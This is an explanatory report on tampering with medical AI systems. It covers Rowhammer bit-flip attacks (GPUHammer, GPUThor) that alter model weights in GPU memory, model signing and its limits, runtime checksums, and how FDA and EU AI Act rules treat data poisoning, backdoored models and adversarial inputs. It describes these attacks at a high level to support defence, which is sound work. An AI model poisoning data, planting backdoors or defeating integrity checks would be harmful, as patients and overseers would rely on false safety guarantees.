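
### Error-correcting memory and its cost

The researchers told Nvidia about the weakness in January 2025. Nvidia published advice on 9 July, according to a Register report that Nussbacher (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. The company urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) for the card's memory. It added that the risk varies with the memory chip, platform, design specification and system settings (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD's notice, *GPUHammer*, recommends the same kind of protection for AMD cards.

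ECC stores extra bits that let the card check whether the data have changed. On the A6000, each block of 16 bytes, enough for eight 16-bit weights, appears to have one extra byte. The card can correct one changed bit in a block, and can detect two but not correct them. Three or more changes can look like a single changed bit elsewhere, and the card may then flip the wrong bit and continue with false data.

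All the faults in the 2025 experiment were single-bit changes, so ECC would have corrected them. In tests by Lin and colleagues, turning ECC on used about 6.5% of the card's memory, reduced the speed of memory transfers by up to 12% and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. A program that normally takes 10 seconds to read a scan would need at most 11. That is a small delay for a hospital, but a cloud company with thousands of cards would need up to a tenth more of them to do the same work.

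### The 2026 follow-up

A year later, the Toronto group showed that ECC was not enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they changed between about 73,000 and 378,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 study. At that density, 387 blocks had two changed bits and 2 blocks had three. Both three-bit errors and most of the two-bit errors were on the A5000.

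The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the company that rented them the other cards did not offer the option. On average, they caused one error an hour that ECC detected but could not repair. Each such error made the card unusable until someone reset it or restarted the computer. They also gained administrator control of the computer containing the card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that this worked on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers demonstrated it only on the A6000.

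For a safety guarantee, a card that stops is much better than one that silently uses a false weight, because the hospital notices and can ask a radiologist to read the scans. On the A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues recorded 94 detected errors and one silent error. With only one silent error, the true share of errors that are silent could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 6%. Even when the card detects an error, it keeps running for about a hundredth of a second before it stops.

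The takeover threatens the weights more than a stray silent error does, because an adversary with administrator control could replace the model, or the software that checks it, without needing another memory fault.

Nvidia issued a new notice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, the notice still recommends ECC, but now as one of several measures. The others include restricting the card's access to the host computer's memory, reviewing who shares each card, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. Nvidia also advises customers who need greater assurance to use its data-centre products. OSG told its members that ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself" and that new driver software would not fully solve the problem.

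The researchers recommend stronger error correction and better protection inside the memory chips, which would require new hardware. They found no changed bits on the newer cards they tested, or on cards with other types of memory, including the type that Nvidia's A100 uses.

In *GPUThor*, written for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) called the attack "partially effective" and described such attacks as largely theoretical. That assessment is reasonable for a computer that runs only trusted software, but less reassuring for a medical AI company that rents part of a shared graphics card. OSG told its members to deal with shared systems first.

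### What a model signature covers

Memory faults are an unusual way for weights to change. A weights file can also change while it is stored on a server or sent between organisations. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out that the team that trains a large general-purpose model is generally not the team that deploys it. The deploying team needs a way to confirm that it has received the model the training team released.

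Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a tool for this purpose in April 2025. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out a standard format for the signatures. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash of every file that belongs to the model. These include the weights, the configuration files and, for a language model, the files that divide text into tokens. Training or test datasets can be on the list too.
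2. It puts the hashes into one list and signs the list with the publisher's private key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
3. The recipient's computer checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. A change to even one weight makes the check fail.

Signing the whole list matters because a program's failure rate depends on more than its weights. A configuration file might contain the threshold above which the head-scan program reports a bleed. If someone raises the threshold, the program misses more bleeds, even though its weights haven't changed. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine the weights from one version with the settings from another, and every signature would still be valid.

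*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training. If the publisher waits until release, a dishonest employee could alter the model before it is signed. Recipients should check the signature straight after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Anyone who deliberately changes the model, for example by training it further or compressing it to run on a smaller computer, should sign the new version. The new version also needs its own test, even if the change was legitimate.

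The guidance also describes signed statements about a model, such as its score on a particular test. Such a statement could tie a safety figure to an exact set of weights. For example, the contractor that locked the IDx-DR eye-screening program for its trial could have signed the program's hash together with its sensitivity. A clinic could then have checked that its own copy had the same hash. The signature would identify who vouched for the figure, but the clinic would still have to decide whether to believe it.

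Nvidia is the clearest adopter. CoSAI reports that every model the company has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with an OpenSSF signature. Google, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Intel and Red Hat contributed to the project, according to Maruseac and colleagues, but that does not mean they sign their own models. Nvidia's practice also does not show how many of its customers check the signatures.

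### What a valid signature does not show

CoSAI claims that signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true only if recipients check the signature and nobody steals the publisher's private key. CoSAI says that certificates that expire quickly can reduce the risk of theft.

A signature also does not verify the quality of the training data. Alber's team could have signed the medical language models it had trained on misinformation, and the models would have passed every check. Adding the datasets' hashes to the signed list would not have helped, because the text was already false. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

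A signature also does not prove that the signer is honest. A company that plants a backdoor in a loan program can still sign the program, and the bank's check will correctly confirm that it came from that company. CoSAI leaves recipients to choose whom to trust. If a signed claim turns out to be false, they know who made it and can stop trusting that publisher. This makes publishers more accountable but does not help people the model has already harmed.

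Signature checks on the file also cannot detect changes to weights already loaded into memory. The GPUHammer fault changed the weights in the graphics card's memory but left the file on disk the same, so a check of the file would have passed both just before loading and after the damage.

### Checking the model while it is in use

A hospital can catch some later changes by regularly running the program on a fixed set of scans and comparing the answers with the original ones. If a fault ruins every answer, a handful of scans will reveal it. If a change affects only 1% of scans, the hospital needs about 300 scans for a 95% chance of seeing a difference. An adversary who knows which scans are in the set could make a change that doesn't affect those answers.

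Checking the weights themselves is more thorough. The software can calculate a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, when it loads them and recalculate it during use. Lin and colleagues list checksums among the defences that other researchers have proposed against memory faults. If the software reads 12 scans an hour and repeats the check hourly, a lasting change can affect about 12 scans before the software detects it, and radiologists can reread those scans. A simple checksum is enough for random faults, but an adversary might be able to make several changes that cancel out in the checksum, so a cryptographic hash is safer.

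*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a finite assessment cannot bound interference that begins after certification unless observation continues and someone can revoke the certificate. For the head-scan program, revocation could mean that the software stops giving answers when its weights no longer match the tested ones, and sends the scans to a radiologist until staff have reloaded and rechecked the model. The check has to run somewhere the adversary does not control, because someone with administrator access to the same computer could make it always report a match.

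## How US and EU rules deal with tampering

A hospital cannot add a signature check to a device that was built without one, so protection against tampering depends heavily on what regulators ask of manufacturers. The FDA asks them to assess attacks separately from ordinary faults, because it does not think anyone can calculate the probability of an attack. A manufacturer can therefore give a failure rate in one document and, in another, describe the attacks that would invalidate that rate. The EU's AI Act links the two assessments more closely, but its requirements for AI in medical devices do not apply until August 2028.

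### Probability and exploitability

Engineers usually rate a safety risk by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, takes this approach. If a software fault makes a drug pump deliver an overdose once in 10 million infusions, and hospitals give 50 million infusions a year with that pump, its maker can expect about five overdoses a year and can decide whether that is acceptable.

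In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its main guidance to manufacturers on the subject, the FDA writes that it is "not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident occurring" from past data or models. The agency says manufacturers should instead rate the exploitability of a weakness, meaning how easily someone could use it and what technical means they would need. Manufacturers should then consider how badly a successful attack could harm patients.

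One reason for the difference is that an attacker can make a rare fault happen constantly. Suppose the head-scan program skips any scan whose file is damaged in a certain way, as one file in 100,000 is. A hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year would expect one skipped scan every ten years, and the developers might reasonably leave the fault alone. But someone who can send files to the program could trigger it every day. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to review known software faults with an attacker in mind, even those they have already judged acceptable.

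Exploitability can also rise while the device stays the same. Penetration testers are specialists who try to break into a system with its owner's permission. If one of them exploits a weakness, the FDA expects criminals to find the same weakness easier to exploit over time. Before a device goes on sale, the FDA lets manufacturers either assume the worst case and add suitable protection, or justify a milder rating that covers the device's whole life. As a cautious assumption, it suggests, for example, treating the hospital network as hostile, with an adversary who can alter, block and repeat messages.

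The FDA's statement about probability is probably too strong for some attacks. Ransomware is common and often indiscriminate, and insurers price coverage for it. The probability of targeted tampering with a medical device is harder to estimate, because there are hardly any recorded cases and a single new discovery can change the risk for every device of the same model.

### Why the two risks cannot be added

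Suppose a program fails in a share *p* of untampered cases, an adversary tampers with a share *q* of all cases, and the program fails in a share *r* of those. The overall failure rate is then:

(1 − *q*)*p* + *qr*

For the head-scan program, the test of 300 scans limits *p* to 1%. If tampering always causes a missed bleed, *r* is 100%. The overall miss rate could be as high as 1.1% if tampering affects one bleed in 1,000, and about 6% if it affects one in 20. The test does not measure *q*, and if somebody altered the test data, the test does not limit *p* either. Without outside knowledge of *q*, the only limit that holds against every adversary is 100%.

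An exploitability rating does not measure how likely an attack is in any given year. CISA scored one of the flaws in the Contec bedside monitor at 9.8 out of 10, which means that an attack would be easy and its effects serious. Anyone who quotes the 1% limit as the program's overall miss rate is in effect assuming that *q* is zero.

The FDA wants the security and safety assessments to be separate but connected. It says manufacturers should explain how they pass security risks that could harm patients on to the safety assessment, and should check that a measure against one kind of risk does not create the other kind. Abbott's pacemaker update needed such a check, because it made an attack harder but occasionally caused a malfunction.

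### Should a failure rate state its conditions?

It makes sense to keep attacks out of the calculation because any value for *q* would be largely invented, and a manufacturer under commercial pressure would be tempted to choose a low one. If *q* were set at one in a million, even a serious weakness would seem harmless and nobody would repair it. Years of ordinary use also make the estimate of *p* more precise, but not that of *q*.

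The security assessment goes to the FDA in one document, while doctors see the failure rate in another. A radiologist who reads that a program misses no more than 1% of bleeds therefore has no way to know that the figure depends on authentic test data, genuine scans and unchanged software.

A manufacturer could deal with this without estimating *q* by stating the conditions under which its claim holds. For example, it could write that the program misses no more than 1% of bleeds, with 95% confidence, when the scans are unaltered and the software is the version that an independent contractor tested. This keeps the calculations for attacks and faults separate, as the FDA wants, but readers would know when the 1% figure no longer applies.

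The main objection is that a radiologist cannot check whether a scan has been altered, so the conditions might only help the manufacturer blame the hospital after an accident. The FDA has a similar concern about manufacturers who pass security risks on to users. It accepts this only if they disclose all the relevant information, and it asks them to consider whether users can manage the risk. Conditions are therefore more useful if the device checks them itself. For example, a program could compare its own weights with the tested version and withdraw the claim if they differ. For conditions that no device can check, such as whether the test data is genuine, the manufacturer could name the organisation that kept the records.

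### What section 524B requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 29 December 2022, and it applies to applications submitted from 29 March 2023. It covers anyone who applies to the FDA to sell a "cyber device", which is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack.

The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly. A device qualifies if it has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or just a USB port, even if the manufacturer never meant anyone to connect it. The agency reasons that somebody may eventually connect any device that can be connected.

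The law gives manufacturers three main duties:

- **Handling vulnerabilities.** They must submit a plan for finding and dealing with weaknesses after the device goes on sale, within a reasonable time. It must include coordinated disclosure, which means procedures for receiving reports from outside researchers and informing users.
- **Updates.** They must maintain processes that give a reasonable assurance of security. They must also offer patches for known unacceptable weaknesses on a regular, justified schedule, and for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.
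- **A component list.** They must provide a software bill of materials, a list of all the software components in the device, including commercial and open-source ones. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, manufacturers can search their lists to see which devices contain it.

The same statute prohibits failing to meet the second duty, so the FDA can treat a failure as a violation of the law rather than just a departure from its advice.

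The law sets no deadline in days for a patch. The FDA accepts that the schedule for a connected thermometer may differ from that for a surgical robot, but warns that an attacker could use the thermometer to reach other equipment. Manufacturers only have to make patches available and cannot force a hospital or patient to install them. Most of Abbott's heart implants still lacked the update after two years. The FDA recommends that manufacturers measure how long a patch takes to reach devices in use.

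Older devices are a bigger gap because Section 524B applies only when a manufacturer submits an application. A device that the FDA cleared before March 2023, such as the Contec monitor, can stay on sale unchanged without meeting the new requirements. If the manufacturer changes an old device in a way that needs a new application, the law applies, even if the change has nothing to do with security. For a new material or sterilisation method, the FDA asks for less paperwork, but the manufacturer still has to supply the component list and a plan, and should disclose whether the device has any critical weaknesses.

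The section protects software and connections but does not cover whether test results are authentic. A laboratory that photocopies old animal records would not violate it, and the FDA handled those cases under its other powers.

### The February 2026 guidance

The FDA lists the February 2026 guidance as final. It differs little from the June 2025 version it replaced. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reported that the agency mainly replaced references to its old quality rules with references to the new ones, which took effect on 2 February and rely on an international standard. The FDA used a procedure for minor changes, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

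The guidance is not binding, and as DLA Piper notes, it does not require specific technical measures. But the FDA decides whether a device may go on sale, so a manufacturer that ignores the guidance risks being refused. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer cannot supply adequate evidence of safety, the agency would probably not find the software equivalent to the older product the manufacturer compared it with. The FDA had cleared the Contec monitor through the same kind of comparison, but reviewers are now supposed to consider threats that have emerged since the older product came out.

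Much of the technical advice concerns whether the software in use is the software that was tested. The FDA recommends that a device install only updates whose origin it can verify, and that it check its software and settings again before running them. The device should also block a return to an older version unless safety requires it, since older versions may contain weaknesses that later patches removed. A monitor designed this way would have rejected the unchecked files that the Contec monitor accepted. The agency also recommends checking software while it runs, which could help against changes made in memory after the file has passed its check.

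The FDA recommends verifying that nobody has altered incoming data in transit and that the values fall within safe limits. It adds that cryptographic checks do not establish whether data are valid. A faulty or compromised sensor can sign a false reading, which will also pass the range check if it is within the safe limits.

The agency also warns against relying on simple checksums, which catch accidental changes but not deliberate ones.

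The FDA also recommends a separate analysis of how a manufacturer would prevent or respond to an attack that could harm several patients. In its example, all the bedside monitors in a ward restart together and there are too few staff to watch every patient. A conventional failure rate for a single monitor would not capture this risk.

Manufacturers should also submit their security test results and state who did the penetration testing and how independent the testers were of the designers. If an outside company did the work, the FDA wants its original report. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to leave out awkward findings, but it would not expose a report that the testers had falsified, as the laboratories in China did with their biological tests.

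### The draft for devices that use AI

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025, gives more specific advice for AI than the general security guidance and comes closer to the requirements of a statistical safety guarantee.

The FDA wants manufacturers to give a confidence interval with every performance figure. A manufacturer should set a target in advance, and the device normally passes only if the whole interval meets it. The agency usually uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. This is stricter than the one-sided limits often used for a test without failures. For the head-scan program with no misses in 300 scans, the two-sided interval puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 1.2% instead of 1%. To claim 1% with this interval, the developers would need 368 scans without a miss.

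In the draft, these intervals account for sampling variation but not for altered records. The FDA does recommend that manufacturers calculate a program's worst-case performance by counting every image it rejects as too poor to read as a failure. The same arithmetic could show how many test results could be altered without invalidating a claim, but the agency does not ask for that.

Under the draft, manufacturers should also explain how they keep test data away from the model's developers. The test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases, and three or more hospitals or health systems in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. The main purpose is to see whether the program works for new patients. Using several sites also makes falsification at one of them easier to notice, because manufacturers should report results by site and an unusually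 good score would stand out. The draft lets manufacturers choose who keeps the test data, whereas in the IDx-DR trial, outside contractors held the locked program and the records.

The FDA also asks the manufacturer to list any differences between the model version it tested and the version it releases, and to assess how they affect safety. During a clinical study, the manufacturer should record which version processed each patient's case. The agency says it is concerned that developers might adjust a model after seeing the test results. The record of versions would also help a hospital detect tampering if it included a hash of the weights, which a model signature can supply.

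The draft lists seven ways an attack could affect an AI device. The last column of the table below gives what each would mean for a safety guarantee.

| Threat | What an attacker might do | Effect on a safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Insert false or altered data | Can worsen the model, or falsify the result if the data are test data |
| Model evasion | Design inputs that the model misclassifies | The tested failure rate does not apply to those inputs |
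| Model bias | Manipulate training data or exploit a known bias | Failures may rise in one group while the average hardly changes |
| Overfitting | Make the model fit its training data too closely | The model does worse on new patients |
| Performance drift | Gradually change the incoming data | The real failure rate moves away from the tested one |
| Model inversion or theft | Copy the model or infer details of it | No direct effect, but a copy can help to find weak points |
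| Data leakage | Gain access to training or patient data | No direct effect unless test cases reach the developers |

Overfitting, bias and drift usually arise without an attacker, so a manufacturer that finds one of them still has to establish the cause. The FDA suggests watching for changes after a device goes on sale, including missing values and duplicate records in the data the device receives. These are typical signs of an accidental fault, whereas a careful adversary would send complete records with plausible values.

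The FDA suggests countering data poisoning by validating and authenticating data, looking for anomalies, using hashes, and training the model on manipulated examples to make it more robust. Some of its suggestions against forged data fit the problem less well. Hidden watermarks can help a company prove it owns a model, but they do not show whether the training data were true. Secure multi-party computation lets several hospitals train a model without showing each other their data, which protects privacy but can make one hospital's false data harder to notice. Differential privacy is more relevant because it limits how much any single record can influence the model. This protection weakens as the number of false records grows, and the agency warns that differential privacy can reduce accuracy.

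Manufacturers are to put the performance results and the security analysis in different parts of the application. The draft recommends that the labelling describe all known limitations of the device and its model. The conditions on which a failure rate depends would fit there, but the draft's examples concern limits of the data, such as having few patients with a rare form of a disease.

The draft was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalising it was among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. Some of the draft's references are now out of date, such as the one to the 2023 version of the security guidance, which the agency has since replaced twice. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including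 how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### CR515 and the FDA's questions

Manufacturers can also consult CR515:2025, a report on the security of medical devices that use machine learning. It comes from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical equipment. The FDA has recognised the report, so manufacturers can cite it in their applications.

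According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, CR515 describes 15 types of threat across the life of a model. Some also appear in the FDA's draft, including data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead the model. Others concern parts of the pipeline that the draft's list covers less. For example, an adversary might change a model's answer after the model has produced it, or tamper with a third-party software library. In the first case, the doctor can see a false result even when the weights and the input are genuine, so checking only those two would not be enough. CR515 adds advice on machine learning to an existing AAMI standard for security risk management and relates each risk to its possible effect on patients.

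Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, has noticed a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI products. The agency asks how manufacturers control their data, whether someone could poison that data, and who can access personal information. Its questions often surprise the firm's clients when a product doesn't connect to the internet and may have only a USB port, or when the agency had never asked for security documents for that product.

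The firm gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest because companies pay it to help answer these questions. But its account fits the FDA's broad definition of a cyber device, under which a USB port is enough to qualify. It also suggests that reviewers are applying ideas from the draft before the agency has made it final.

### The Illumina settlement

US authorities can also act outside the application process. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations about the security of its products. A former Illumina manager had brought the case as a whistleblower under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. The former manager was to receive $1.9 million of the settlement.

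The government alleged that Illumina sold sequencing systems with security weaknesses to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. It accused the company of lacking an adequate security programme and of falsely stating that its software met recognised security standards. The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine.

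Illumina denied the allegations and settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether the government was right. The case does not establish that anyone altered a genetic test result.

The government's argument matters because it does not depend on a successful attack. Most of the cases in medicine have no known victim, so an ordinary injury claim would be hard to bring. Under the False Claims Act, the government can instead argue that it paid for security it did not get. But this argument works only when public money is involved and the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that its statements were false. The $9.8 million settlement was also small for a company with annual revenue of more than $4 billion.

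This case is relevant to manufacturers that attach conditions to their failure rates. If a manufacturer tells a federal hospital that the installed software is identical to the tested version, knowing it cannot check, the statement itself could create a legal risk.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires "high-risk" AI systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The instructions for use of these systems must state their accuracy, which is the responsibility of providers, the companies that put them on the market.

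The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack:

- manipulation of the training data, which the law calls data poisoning
- manipulation of ready-made components used in training, such as a model that another company has already trained
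- inputs designed to make the model give a wrong answer
- attacks on confidentiality, and attacks that exploit flaws in the model.

The list names training data but not test or calibration data. Falsified test results could still put a provider in breach because the stated accuracy would be wrong. Another article also sets quality requirements for test data.

The rules are harder to apply to altered scans. If someone edits a cancer out of a scan and a program then finds none, the program has arguably made no mistake. The general duty to resist interference might still apply, but it concerns weaknesses in the AI system, and the weakness may be in the hospital's image archive. The program's provider could reasonably argue that it does not control the archive. A regulator could answer that the program should have checked the scan for a digital signature, although few scanners add one.

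Article 13 of the same law comes close to requiring a conditional safety claim. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system, and describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. A provider that knows its accuracy figure fails on altered scans would therefore have good reason to say so next to the figure. The law does not prescribe wording, so a provider might try to meet the requirement with a general warning about cyberattacks, from which a doctor would learn very little.

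The EU's AI Act and Medical Device Regulation both define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Neither definition makes the FDA's distinction between probability and exploitability. A manufacturer that sells in both the US and the EU can use an exploitability rating for its security work, but in the EU it still has to fit the result into a definition of risk that includes probability.

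### How the AI Act meets the medical device rules

Under the EU's AI Act, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries authorise to check products before sale. Most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients needs this assessment. The notified body is to check the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so these products do not need a second approval, and the manufacturer can combine the two sets of documents.

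The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software and to protect devices against unauthorised access. It does not mention data poisoning or inputs designed to mislead a model. Article 15 of the AI Act therefore adds specific AI threats to a general duty that manufacturers already have.

The EU's AI requirements for medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. The new date also covers AI in other regulated products. The requirements for high-risk uses that the law lists separately, such as software for selecting job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027.

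Like the United States, the EU treats older products more leniently. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A diagnostic program sold in early 2028 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 15, although the general security duties for medical devices would still apply.

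The requirements may also change before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could instead add AI requirements to the device rules. Manufacturers would then have a single set of rules to follow, but their duty to deal with data poisoning and manipulated inputs would depend on what the Commission added.
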